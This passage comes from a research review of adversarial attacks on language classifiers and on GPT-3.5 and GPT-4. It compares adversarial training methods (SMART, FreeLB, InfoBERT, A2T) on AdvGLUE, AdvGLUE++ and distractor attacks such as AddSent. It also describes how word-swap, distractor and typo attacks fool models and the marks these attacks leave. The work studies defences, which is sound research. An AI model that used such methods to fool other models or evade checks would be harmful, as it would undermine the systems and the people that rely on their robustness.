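| Did not fool all the surrogates | 61.5 | 41.4 | 56.0 | 63.6 | 50.7 |
| Too many words changed | 16.0 | 39.4 | 21.4 | 18.6 | 34.0 |
| Workers disagreed | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.1 | 9.2 | 5.7 |
| Workers agreed on a different label | 3.9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Total | 89.6 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 94.6 | 95.1 |

On four of the five tasks, more than half of all the examples dropped out because they did not fool all three surrogate models. People saw only the 15% to 23% of examples that passed the automatic steps, and they rejected between 53% and 71% of those, or 10% to 14% of the total. That rate of invalid examples is high enough to distort any measurement of transfer that relies on unchecked attacks. The rate may be lower among the examples that people never saw, since a rewording that fools three models is probably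 more likely than most to have changed the meaning.

### SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT

All three methods work with word vectors and need no list of synonyms. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) designed *SMART* to stop large models from overfitting when trained on a small dataset. It adds two penalties to the ordinary loss.

1. It adds a little random noise to the word vectors of a text and then adjusts the noise, using the gradient, so that the model's output changes as much as possible. The shift must stay below a limit ε.
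2. The first penalty grows with the difference between the outputs for the shifted and the unshifted text. The correct label plays no part in it.
3. The second penalty grows with the difference between the model's current outputs and those of a running average of its earlier versions, so that no single update changes the model too much.

With the first penalty, training minimises

L(θ) + λ · average over texts x of [ max over ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε of D(f(x̃), f(x)) ]

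Here f gives the model's output probabilities, D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty makes the model smoother, so that small changes to its input have little effect on its output. In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues set ε to 0.00001 for each number in a vector. Replacing a word moves its vector much further than that, so SMART can protect against real word swaps only if the smoothness extends well beyond the region where training enforces it.

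*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) keeps the correct label in the calculation, so it is a form of embedding-space training as defined earlier.

1. It starts from a small random shift of the word vectors and computes the loss for the correct label.
2. One backward pass through the network gives two gradients, one for the shift and one for the model's parameters. FreeLB saves the second and uses the first to move the shift towards a higher loss.
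3. After K rounds it updates the parameters once, using the average of the saved gradients.

The model therefore learns from K shifted versions of every text with little more computation than it takes to find the last one. Zhu and colleagues wrote that they were setting aside the security benefits of adversarial training to study its effect on accuracy on ordinary text. They also argued that their attack is strictly stronger than one on real text, because it can produce vectors that correspond to no word. The argument holds only for word changes that stay within the size limit on the shift.

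Only InfoBERT was designed mainly to resist attacks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) based it on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The paper's first author also led the work on AdvGLUE.

1. One penalty reduces the information that each word's vector T_i carries about the exact word X_i. The ordinary loss preserves what the model needs to predict the label.
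2. The method then computes how strongly the loss reacts to a shift in each word's vector. It sets aside the words with the strongest reactions as fragile and those with the weakest, such as punctuation, as uninformative. One suggested setting keeps the words ranked between 50% and 80%.
3. A further term raises the mutual information between the remaining words and Z, the vector that represents the whole sentence.

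For a text of n words, with M words kept in step 2, training maximises

I(Y; T) − nβ · Σ I(X_i; T_i) + α · Σ I(T_k; Z)

The first sum runs over all the words and the second over the words that are kept. I stands for mutual information, Y is the label, and α and β are weights.

### Average scores and the tasks behind them

The table shows average accuracy (%) over the five tasks. QQP's score also includes F1, which balances missed duplicates against false ones.

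| Model | Original GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 |
| BERT with SMART | 85.70 | 30.29 |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.62 | 53.71 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.28 | 50.47 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.06 | 46.04 |

SMART raised RoBERTa's score but lowered BERT's, FreeLB made almost no difference on average, and InfoBERT lowered the score by more than four points. Even SMART's gain was narrow when broken down by task.

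| Task | RoBERTa | With SMART | With FreeLB | With InfoBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 58.5 | 50.9 | 61.7 | 47.6 |
| MNLI | 45.2 | 40.8 | 29.6 | 45.8 |
| RTE | 45.4 | 70.4 | 62.2 | 39.5 |
| QNLI | 52.5 | 52.2 | 62.3 | 54.9 |
| QQP | 49.5 | 54.3 | 36.6 | 42.4 |

RTE adds 5.0 points to SMART's gain in the average, and the other four tasks together subtract 1.5. Without RTE, RoBERTa would average 51.4 alone and 49.5 with SMART. RTE counts for a fifth of the average but has only 304 of the 4,978 test examples. RoBERTa with SMART got 76 more RTE examples right than ordinary RoBERTa, but roughly 70 to 100 fewer examples right across the whole benchmark.

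RoBERTa's starting accuracy on RTE was also unusually low, at 45.4%. Always answering "not entailment" would score 59.5%, because that is the correct answer for 181 of the 304 pairs. Part of the gain could come from a shift towards this more common answer, though SMART's 70.4% is too high for that to explain all of it. SMART may also have reduced overfitting on a small training set, as Jiang and colleagues designed it to do, since it raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the original RTE from 86.6% to 91.0%. The gain didn't carry over to BERT, whose score on the attacked RTE pairs fell from 40.5% to 38.2% with SMART.

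Higher accuracy on ordinary text did not come with greater robustness. SMART and InfoBERT both slightly improved RoBERTa's score on the original SST-2 sentences but lowered its score on the attacked ones, by 7.6 and 10.9 points respectively.

### Gains and losses by attack

The next table shows how many points each method added to RoBERTa's score, or took from it, in each group of attacks.

| Group | RoBERTa | SMART | FreeLB | InfoBERT |
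|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 56.5 | +6.4 | −4.6 | −1.1 |
| Typos | 57.2 | +0.8 | −4.0 | −1.4 |
| Context-aware swaps | 60.5 | +4.6 | −7.6 | −1.5 |
| Knowledge-guided swaps | 49.8 | +12.8 | +1.3 | +1.5 |
| Combined word changes | 55.9 | +5.5 | −3.7 | −0.4 |
| Changes of syntax | 50.5 | +4.8 | +0.3 | −5.9 |
| Distractors | 41.9 | −1.8 | −4.2 | −10.4 |
| CheckList | 37.8 | +1.5 | +29.1 | −3.5 |
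| StressTest | 28.4 | 0.0 | −4.6 | +13.9 |
| ANLI | 16.6 | −1.0 | +12.4 | −2.1 |
| AdvSQuAD | 35.1 | −3.5 | +29.8 | +8.8 |

SMART appears to protect against changes to words and syntax but not against distractors or human-written tests. This may have more to do with RTE than with the method itself, although one would expect the same pattern from a method that makes the model less sensitive to small changes in word vectors. Each group's score is an average over tasks, so the knowledge-guided group's 27 RTE pairs count for as much as its 175 SST-2 sentences, and ten more correct answers on those pairs would raise the group's score by 7.4 points. The four human-written groups contain no RTE pairs, and SMART gained at most 1.5 points in them. On BERT, SMART improved the score in only one of the 11 groups, near-synonyms.

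FreeLB's results are almost the reverse. Although it trains on shifted word vectors, it did worse in four of the five word-level groups, and its large gains came on CheckList, ANLI and AdvSQuAD. The AdvSQuAD gain is the least reliable. The 29.8 points amount to 17 of 57 examples, and the correct answer for all 57 is that the sentence does not answer the question. A model that became more inclined to give that answer would score higher without getting better at ignoring distractions. The CheckList gain rests on 303 examples and is harder to dismiss, but those examples come from templates about negation and time, so they may test only a few abilities many times over.

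Wang and colleagues report a single score for each model, without the spread across repeated training runs. They tried a range of settings for each of the three robust methods and reported the best result, but used one fixed set of settings for ordinary RoBERTa. This should favour the robust methods, which makes their small average gains even less impressive.

### What AdvGLUE leaves open about transfer

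SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT train on shifts in vector space or on measures of information, and AdvGLUE measures how far that training helps with real text. None of the models in this comparison trained directly on examples from any of the 14 attacks, such as TextFooler, so there is no baseline for calculating a transfer ratio. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, describes AdvGLUE as "exposing defense overfitting to attack families". The results do not support that description, because a defence can overfit to a family of attacks only if it has trained on one.

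The filter also makes the scores harder to interpret. AdvGLUE is a replay test, and its filter kept only those automatic examples that fooled all three surrogates, so it favours weaknesses that models share. If a training method removed the weaknesses peculiar to one model but left the shared ones, AdvGLUE would show little benefit, even if fresh attacks had become much harder. As with other replay tests, the scores could also overstate a method's benefit. The ordinary RoBERTa in the comparison is nearly identical to one of the surrogates, so almost any change to its training might raise its score.

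Wang and colleagues considered a version of this objection, that a model could top the ranking just by making different mistakes from the surrogates. They replied that the examples expose weaknesses common to many models, and pointed to ELECTRA, which was not a surrogate but averaged only 41.69, below RoBERTa's 50.21. This evidence is mixed, because ELECTRA did far worse than RoBERTa on MNLI and RTE but slightly better on the other three tasks. Still, the choice of base model affected the scores much more than the choice of training method. DeBERTa with no robust training averaged 60.86, 7 points above RoBERTa with SMART.

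### Changing words or shifting vectors

A direct comparison needs fresh attacks on models trained in both ways. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) made such a comparison on film reviews in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*. They trained a small BERT with seven methods. Three change real words (A2T, A2T-MLM and BERT-Attack), two add reworded text without an attack (SSMBA and back-translation), and two shift word vectors.

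The two vector methods are simpler relatives of FreeLB and SMART. PGD-AT finds a shift that raises the loss and trains the model to give the correct label anyway. LDS finds a shift that changes the output and penalises the change. Altinisik and colleagues worked out the effect of each on the simplest possible model, a line y = θx fitted to a set of points. For a fixed shift δ, LDS gives the slope

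θ = Σ x_i y_i ÷ Σ (x_i² + δ²)

LDS adds a δ² term to the denominator of an ordinary fit, which makes the line flatter and its output less sensitive to changes in x. Too much flattening makes the line fit the data badly.

The table shows attack success rates (%) against the trained models, leaving out SSMBA, which made little difference.

| Data | Attack | Ordinary | A2T | A2T-MLM | BERT-Attack | Back-translation | LDS | PGD-AT |
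|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | TextFooler | 82.1 | 77.9 | 79.7 | 79.3 | 72.8 | 88.6 | 87.8 |
| MR | A2T | 33.8 | 27.6 | 30.8 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| MR | BAE | 52.1 | 44.1 | 45.5 | 44.0 | 47.1 | 55.3 | 52.9 |
| MR | PSO | 79.8 | 75.0 | 72.7 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 80.6 | 86.5 | 65.3 | 72.8 | 45.9 | 91.5 | 94.7 |
| IMDB | A2T | 59.5 | 51.1 | 43.7 | 49.4 | 36.4 | 56.9 | 43.0 |
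| IMDB | BAE | 68.8 | 65.0 | 52.5 | 57.9 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 61.0 |
| IMDB | PSO | 46.4 | 35.3 | 35.4 | 30.2 | 42.8 | 70.8 | 66.2 |

Training on shifted vectors worked very well against one attack but made models more vulnerable to others. PGD-AT cut A2T's success on the short MR reviews by 12.9 points, while training on A2T itself cut it by 6.2, a transfer ratio of 2.1. The ratio on IMDB was 2.0. But PGD-AT also raised TextFooler's success on IMDB from 80.6% to 94.7% and PSO's from 46.4% to 66.2%. A2T tightly limits changes, so its examples probably stay near the original text, where vector training offers protection. TextFooler and PSO can move further away. This could also explain why FreeLB did badly on most of AdvGLUE's word swaps.

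Altinisik and colleagues concluded that training on changed words gives better robustness than shifting vectors. Attack success rates averaged over the four attacks support this, at 56% to 57% for changed words and 61% to 62% for shifted vectors on MR, and 49% to 60% and 66% to 71% respectively on IMDB. Their explanation, that only training on changed words can match the attack used in the test, is less convincing. A2T is the only attack used in both training and testing, and training on it was not the best defence against it on either dataset. On IMDB, back-translation beat every other method against three of the four attacks, even though it never searches for the model's mistakes. Altinisik and colleagues attribute this to the length of IMDB reviews, which gives back-translation more material to vary.

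The results also conflict with those of Yoo and Qi. On IMDB, A2T training raised TextFooler's success rate from 80.6% to 86.5% here, whereas Yoo and Qi measured a fall from 85.0% to 66.0% with the same training method, attack and dataset. They also found that A2T training improved accuracy on clean film reviews, but here accuracy on MR fell from 85.3% to 83.6%. The two groups may have used different BERT sizes and settings. Whatever the reason, a single result for A2T on IMDB is weak evidence about whether its protection transfers.

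PGD-AT, which shifts vectors, slightly raised accuracy on clean text on both datasets, reaching 86.6% on MR. Zhu and colleagues had aimed for such a gain with FreeLB. PGD-AT was also much faster than A2T. Four epochs on IMDB took 158 minutes with PGD-AT and 1,600 with A2T, compared with 79 for ordinary training.

### AdvGLUE++ and large language models

The scores above are for models from 2018 to 2020. Larger models soon did better without any training on these attacks. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE by describing each task in a prompt. GPT-4 scored 78.2%, compared with 65.8% for the best model on the benchmark's public ranking. GPT-4 scored 87.6% on the original versions of the same texts, so the attacks lowered its score by about nine points, compared with 27 for the top-ranked model.

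The comparison overstates GPT-4's robustness, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the examples to fool models like BERT. *DecodingTrust* therefore introduced AdvGLUE++, built by running five word-level attacks against Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, three newer open chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. These are the same word-level attacks AdvGLUE used, though *DecodingTrust* refers to CompAttack as SemAttack. The table gives accuracy (%).

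| Examples | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original GLUE | 79.1 | 87.6 |
| AdvGLUE | 67.4 | 78.2 |
| AdvGLUE++, made against Alpaca | 49.2 | 55.6 |
| AdvGLUE++, made against Vicuna | 50.4 | 59.0 |
| AdvGLUE++, made against StableVicuna | 59.7 | 63.3 |

GPT-4's apparent robustness thus depended heavily on which model the attacks had searched against, and so did the ranking of the attacks. TextFooler's examples fooled GPT-4 57.2% of the time when the search was against Vicuna, but only 28.9% of the time when it was against StableVicuna. These rates count every wrong answer as a success for the attack, including answers GPT-4 would have got wrong without it. Some scores are also suspiciously low. On the Alpaca version of QQP, GPT-4 got 23.1% right and GPT-3.5 got 24.6%, when guessing would give about 50%. Either the two models share a serious weakness or many of the labels no longer fit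 the altered questions.

On the original AdvGLUE, attacks on GPT-4 had an average success rate of 31.6% when they changed whole sentences and 19.8% when they changed words. GPT-4 made no errors on the 57 AdvSQuAD examples, but the StressTest distractors succeeded 37.2% of the time. *DecodingTrust* also tried a prompt that warned the models about typos, synonyms and grammatical errors. The warning raised GPT-4's score by only 0.2 points and lowered GPT-3.5's by 3.3.

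Researchers were still using both benchmarks in 2025. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 language models on 576 AdvGLUE prompts and 38,054 from AdvGLUE++. They list GPT-4o's susceptibility to adversarial attacks among their main findings and note that a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4 performed poorly on the MNLI prompts. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) used AdvGLUE++ to measure how much accuracy compressed language models lose under attack. Both papers reused examples generated against models from 2023 or earlier, and the public part of AdvGLUE may have been in newer models' training data. A good score on these examples is therefore weak evidence that a 2026 system would withstand attacks newly generated against it.

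Newer attacks do run such searches. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* reports that swaps guided by a masked language model, the approach behind BAE and BERT-Attack, still succeed and leave the text much more readable than swaps guided by gradients. Its examples include successful attacks on large language models that generate text.

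## The view that models learned to spot the attack

A hardened model may do well by recognising the attack, without learning which changes leave the answer the same. It would then fail against any attack it does not recognise. The best evidence for this explanation comes from reading comprehension, where Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, found that a model trained to resist a misleading sentence at the end of a passage lost most of that protection when the sentence came first. The evidence for word swaps is less direct. Synonym attacks leave marks that a program can detect, but that does not prove that hardened classifiers rely on them.

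### How a mark can lower the loss

An attack artefact is a feature of attacked text that comes from the attack procedure and is unrelated to meaning, such as a rare word or a change that always appears in the same position. Adversarial training rewards any rule that labels the attacked examples correctly, and a rule based on an artefact may be easier to learn than one based on meaning.

Suppose that a model g sorts reviews into positive and negative, and that every attacked review in the training set contains a rare word that ordinary reviews lack. If the training set includes only successful attacks, g gets all of these reviews wrong. Let m(x) be 1 if text x contains such a word and 0 if it does not. The following rule labels every attacked review correctly and changes nothing on clean text:

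h(x) = g(x) if m(x) = 0

h(x) = the opposite of g(x) if m(x) = 1

The rule uses no knowledge of synonyms. An attack that leaves no rare words fools h exactly as often as it fools g, so the transfer ratio is 0. The rule also scores perfectly on replayed examples but fails under a fresh attack, which only needs to insert a rare word that g handles correctly. Si and colleagues found a similar contrast between replays and fresh attacks, though it could have other causes. A real network would probably learn a less extreme rule, such as giving rare words less weight.

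### AddSent and AddSentMod

The idea goes back to *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017). The paper uses SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, in which every answer is a string of words from the paragraph. Its AddSent attack adds a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it.

1. It changes the meaning of the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
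2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, from a list with one fake answer for each of 26 types. In this case the list gives "Central Park".
3. About 50 rules turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each correct the grammar, and three others remove any sentence that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the real answer. The attack tries the remaining versions at the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that produces the model's worst answer.

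AddSent lowered the average F1 score of 16 published models, which measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one, from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four models Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence.

They then retrained one of these models, BiDAF. Crowd work on the whole training set would have cost too much, so they used only the first three steps to make a distracting sentence for each training example. They trained one BiDAF on the original and altered examples, and another on the original examples alone. To check what the retrained model had learned, they made a variant of the attack, AddSentMod, which uses different fake answers (for instance, "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person) and puts the distracting sentence at the beginning of the paragraph. The table gives F1 scores.

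| Test | Ordinary BiDAF | BiDAF trained with AddSent examples |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Training added 35.6 points against AddSent but only 4.9 against AddSentMod. The two attacks did almost equal damage to the ordinary model, so the difference can't be due to AddSentMod being a stronger attack. Jia and Liang inferred that the hardened model had only learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

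The scores don't fully support that inference. AddSentMod changed both the added sentence's position and the fake answers, so the experiment does not separate their effects. The model also cannot have ignored the last sentence of every paragraph, because it would then have missed all the real answers there, and its F1 on unaltered paragraphs fell by only 0.7 points. It may have ignored last sentences only when they also resembled the question.

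A distracting sentence also differs from a paraphrase in the kind of failure it exposes. As Jia and Liang point out, a model that fails on a reworded text is too sensitive to a change it should ignore, whereas one that fails on AddSent is not sensitive enough to a difference that matters, such as the one between ABC and NBC. Their experiment shows that adversarial training can teach a model an artefact, but not how often this happens when the training examples are rewordings.

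### Separating position from fake answers

Wang and Bansal repeated the experiment with a stronger version of BiDAF and changed one thing at a time. AddSentPrepend moves AddSent's sentence to the beginning and leaves the fake answers alone. AddSentRandom puts it at a random position. They also wrote a new procedure for making training examples, AddSentDiverse, which places the sentence at random and draws the fake answer from all the SQuAD answers of the right type. In both kinds of adversarial training, attacked examples made up 20% of the data. The results in F1 were:

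| Training | No attack | AddSent | AddSentPrepend | AddSentRandom | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

Moving the added sentence to the beginning lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and also changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1. Position therefore accounted for most of the failure. Training on AddSentDiverse removed nearly all of the failure, though the resulting model scored 2.6 points lower on AddSent itself than the AddSent-trained model did.

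Wang and Bansal also trained models with varied fake answers but a fixed position. With F1 in place of success rates, the transfer ratio from last-sentence to first-sentence distractors is

(51.96 − 41.46) ÷ (79.81 − 41.46) = 10.50 ÷ 38.35 ≈ 0.27

In the other direction, the ratio is 0.48. If the models had learned only the position, both ratios would be close to zero, so they had also learned something else.

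Their most convincing evidence is a prediction. In a paragraph of n sentences, they reasoned, a model will suspect sentence number a of being the distractor in proportion to

P(X = a) + P(Y = n − a)

X is the distractor's position in the training examples counted from the front, and Y is its position counted from the back, with 0 for the last sentence. SQuAD paragraphs are short, so a distractor that is always the sixth sentence usually falls near the end. The formula predicts that a model trained on such examples will do much better when the test distractor comes last than when it comes first, and that a model trained with the distractor third will do only slightly better. The measured F1 scores fit this prediction. The model trained with the distractor sixth scored 77.7 when the test distractor came last and 64.4 when it came first, while the model trained with it third scored 75.5 and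 72.8.

### Distractors of other kinds

Randomising the position and the fake answers did not make models robust to distracting text in general. In *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained four newer models on AddSentDiverse and tested them with five kinds of added text. The table shows F1 for the smaller version of BERT, which scored 88.4 without an attack. The last column gives the share of the points lost to each attack that training recovered.

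| Test | Added text | Ordinary | Trained on AddSentDiverse | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | Altered question with a fake answer | 49.9 | 80.4 | 79% |
| AddAny | String of question words and common words | 47.8 | 84.9 | 91% |
| AddAnyExtend | The same, from a wider vocabulary | 52.8 | 61.2 | 24% |
| AddAnsCtx | Answer sentence without the answer | 74.4 | 76.9 | 18% |
| AddNegAns | Negated answer sentence with a fake answer | 69.9 | 73.5 | 19% |

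The gain on the last three tests averaged only 1.7 points across the four models. QANet, the only one not related to BERT, got worse on all three tests.

AddSent and AddAny both reuse many of the question's words. BERT may have learned to discount text that does this, since it is another feature that AddSentDiverse examples share. This would explain why the model resisted AddAny's gibberish so well. The scores also fit the explanation from Liu and colleagues, that the AddSentDiverse training examples resemble the AddSent and AddAny test examples more than those of the other three tests.

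Models can gain some protection against distractors without training on them. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reports that embedding-space training raised RoBERTa's F1 on AddSent by about five points. This training only shifts word vectors, so the model has no fixed distractor position or fake answer to learn. BiDAF gained about as much on AddSentMod, so its gain may also have little to do with the distractors in its training data, although the two models are very different.

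### Rare words as a mark of synonym attacks

Synonym attacks don't change words at a fixed position, but they tend to replace common words with rarer ones. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous" in the phrase "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy". Mozes and colleagues counted how often the old and new words occurred in the training data for PWWS and three other attacks on RoBERTa. The Random attack swaps random words for random WordNet synonyms, Prioritized picks the most damaging synonym for each random word, and Genetic evolves a population of altered texts. The table shows roughly how many times rarer the typical substitute was than the original word, leaving out words that never occurred in the training data.

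| Attack | IMDB | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25 | 4 |
| Prioritized | 25 | 4 |
| Genetic | 12 | 2 |
| PWWS | 7 | 2 |

Mozes and colleagues built a simple detector based on this difference. It replaces each rare word with a more common one of similar meaning, and flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its first answer drops by more than a threshold. They set the threshold so that the detector flagged at most a tenth of clean validation texts. Against attacks on RoBERTa, the detector's F1, a score lowered by both missed attacks and false alarms, ranged from 67.7 to 91.4.

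The Random attack leaves a larger frequency gap than PWWS, even though it never searches for the model's mistakes. Much of the gap therefore comes from the synonym list, presumably because most synonyms of a common word are rarer than the word itself. Other synonym attacks should also leave a gap, so a model that learned to react to rare words should gain some protection against all of them. This could be one reason A2T training carried over to attacks based on WordNet and HowNet.

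A model that reacts to rare words may also have learned something about meaning, if it has learned to read a rare word as its common synonym. When Mozes and colleagues used a program to replace the rare words in IMDB reviews attacked by PWWS with more common synonyms, RoBERTa's accuracy on those reviews rose from 41.0% to 75.4%, while its accuracy on clean reviews fell by only 0.2 points. Rarity may even be part of why the attacks work, since they became much weaker when limited to equally common substitutes. Mozes and colleagues attribute this to the attacks having fewer words to choose from.

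*Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that people trying to fool a classifier also choose rarer words, but the drop in word frequency was smaller than in any of the four automatic attacks studied. If a hardened model relies on rare words to spot attacks, it should be less robust to human rewording than to automatic attacks.

### Detecting and naming attacks

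The largest study of such marks uses TCAB, a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks on classifiers for sentiment and abusive language. The collection covers 12 attack methods, including TextFooler, BAE, PSO and DeepWordBug, used against BERT, RoBERTa and a similar model called XLNet. In *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Xie, Brophy and colleagues trained detectors to tell attacked texts from clean ones. The detectors used BERT's representation of the text, surface features such as word length, the probability of each word according to a language model, and the internal activity of the attacked classifier. They were right 84% to 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

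Those figures are for attacks the detectors had seen in training. To test the detectors on unseen attacks, Xie and colleagues left one of three attacks out of training at a time: Pruthi's typos, FasterGenetic's word swaps, and VIPER's look-alike characters. Average accuracy was 82% for one type of detector and 86% for the other, with individual results between 66% and 98%.

*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a later paper on the collection, is more relevant because it includes a BERT trained to detect attacks from the text alone, which is all a hardened classifier receives. Its accuracy was between 87% and 94% for attacks on RoBERTa, so BERT can clearly learn the marks of an attack when it is trained to find them. These experiments do not test whether it also learns them when it is trained to judge sentiment.

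The detection results offer evidence both for and against transfer. A detector can recognise an unseen attack only if it shares marks with attacks in the training data, and shared marks should help protection carry over. But attacks also leave distinctive marks. When Asthana and colleagues trained programs to identify which attack had produced a text, the best program on each dataset was right 57% to 80% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. A model that relied on these distinctive marks would gain little protection against other attacks.

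Some attacks are easier to confuse than others. In Xie and colleagues' results, the program correctly named about 28% of FasterGenetic's examples and attributed another 25% to TextFooler. Both attacks use word vectors to choose substitutes. The program almost never confused VIPER, which uses look-alike characters, with other attacks. If hardened models rely on marks, training should transfer best between attacks that such programs confuse. Training on A2T transferred weakly to TextFooler on SNLI even though both attacks use the same word vectors, which counts against this prediction. However, TextFooler's wider search may find substitutes without the marks.

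TCAB also suggests why a model might depend on marks left by an attack. Asthana and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate a sample of the attacked texts, and the original label still fitted only about half of the sentiment examples, compared with 81% of the abusive ones. One attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". If adversarial training keeps the label "negative" for the new sentence, a model that classifies the sentence by its meaning will be counted as wrong. The model can lower its loss on that example only by memorising it or by detecting a mark left by the attack.

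### Whether changes that are easy to spot respond better to training

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) tested a closely related idea in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*. They first measured how easily a model learns to spot a given change to a text.

1. They gave every training text a random label, 0 or 1, so that its meaning was no help in predicting the label.
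2. They altered texts labelled 1 with a probability p, for instance by adding typos. The alteration was then the only useful clue to the label.
3. They trained a model on these texts. They then compared its accuracy on altered test texts labelled 1 with its accuracy on the same texts unaltered. A large difference meant that the change was easy to spot.

They did this at several values of p for eight kinds of change, four models and three datasets. On IMDB, spellings such as "qui3t" were the easiest to spot on average, and misplaced spaces the hardest. Changes that a model spotted easily damaged it more after ordinary training, and adding examples of them to the training data helped more.

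This last result would be expected if models learn to recognise the changes in their training data. It could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the changes that were easiest to spot did the most damage, so there was more accuracy to recover. The eight changes Zhang and colleagues chose were also simple ones that do not search for a model's errors, and none was a synonym swap.

A transfer test could help separate these explanations. If the model relies on recognizing an easily spotted change, training on that change should help a lot against it and very little against others. If the model has learned a more general tolerance, the protection should carry over.

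### Predictions and work on model internals

If the artefact view is right, a hardened model should also react to the mark when no attack is present. A model that gives rare words less weight should do worse on a clean review whose verdict depends on one, such as "the acting is execrable". A model that gives last sentences less weight should miss more of the real answers found there. Explanations based on narrow training, small models or faulty test examples give no particular reason to expect either error. In the two AddSent experiments, F1 on unaltered paragraphs fell by less than one point, so any such effect on ordinary questions must have been small overall. It could still be large for the minority of questions with answers in the last sentence.

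The view also predicts that protection will disappear when only the mark that identifies the attack changes. Wang and Bansal tested this for distractors by changing only their position. An equivalent test for synonym attacks would be to train a model on rare substitutes and attack it with common ones, keeping the source of synonyms, the search and the number of candidates the same.

Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of networks, could test more directly whether models rely on marks. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compared two copies of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. Both were trained on the same additional text, but one was also hardened with embedding-space training. On a task that requires choosing the correct name from two, the hardened copy used 1,196 internal features and the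 ordinary one used 1,612. Reproducing 90% of the behaviour took about 1,000 internal connections in the hardened copy and 4,000 in the ordinary one, but reproducing 85% took about 1,000 in both.

A simpler mechanism could reflect either a shallow cue or a better solution, so these numbers do not support the artefact view over the alternative. The training also shifted vectors rather than swapping words, so there were no rare substitutes to recognise. The same matched comparison would be more informative if it used a model trained on TextFooler and looked for features that respond to rare words. Those features would need careful checking, because *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that the features interpretability tools identify can change substantially when a sentence is paraphrased, and that the change may come from the tool or from the model itself.

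## The view that training covered too few kinds of change

On this view, protection fails to carry over because training on one kind of rewording teaches a model nothing directly about the others, whether or not the model has also learned an artefact. Experiments with typing errors in machine translation support this view well, since models coped with the kinds of error included in their training and usually failed on the rest. The view explains less well why training on one kind of error sometimes made another kind more harmful, and why some models gained protection against changes quite unlike those in their training.

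### What inclusion guarantees

Let A(x) be the invariance set of a text x, and let B(x) be the set of changed versions that some other attack can produce. Let R(f; A) be the share of texts for which at least one version in A(x) makes the model f err. If B(x) lies inside A(x) for every text, then

R(f; B) ≤ R(f; A)

because any version in B that fools the model is also in A. If the sets only overlap, a low error on A limits the errors on the shared versions and no others. If they have nothing in common, R(f; A) sets no limit on R(f; B). Protection should therefore carry over fully when A contains B, partly when they overlap, and not at all when they are disjoint.

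The "fully" holds only if the model is robust on the whole of A, and training covers just a sample of it. The "not at all" doesn't follow from the inequality, since a model with no constraint outside A may still behave well there. For example, the LSTM that Morris and colleagues trained on TextFooler's synonyms also became much harder to fool with typos, although the two sets of changes barely overlap. The view therefore also needs the empirical claim that networks generalise little beyond the kinds of change they were trained on.

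The view also needs sets of changes that someone can define before the test. Otherwise any failure of transfer could count as proof that B lay outside A. Letter changes work well here because it is easy to tell whether one kind contains another.

### Typing errors in French

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, trained models to translate TED talks into English. Their main model, charCNN, builds its representation of each word from the word's letters. For each kind of error they made one noisy copy of the training set, trained a model on it, and tested that model on every kind:

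- **Swap** exchanges two neighbouring letters inside a word ("noise" becomes "nosie").
- **Middle scramble** reorders all the letters except the first and last ("nisoe").
- **Full scramble** reorders all the letters ("iones").
- **Keyboard typo** replaces one letter with that of a neighbouring key ("noide").
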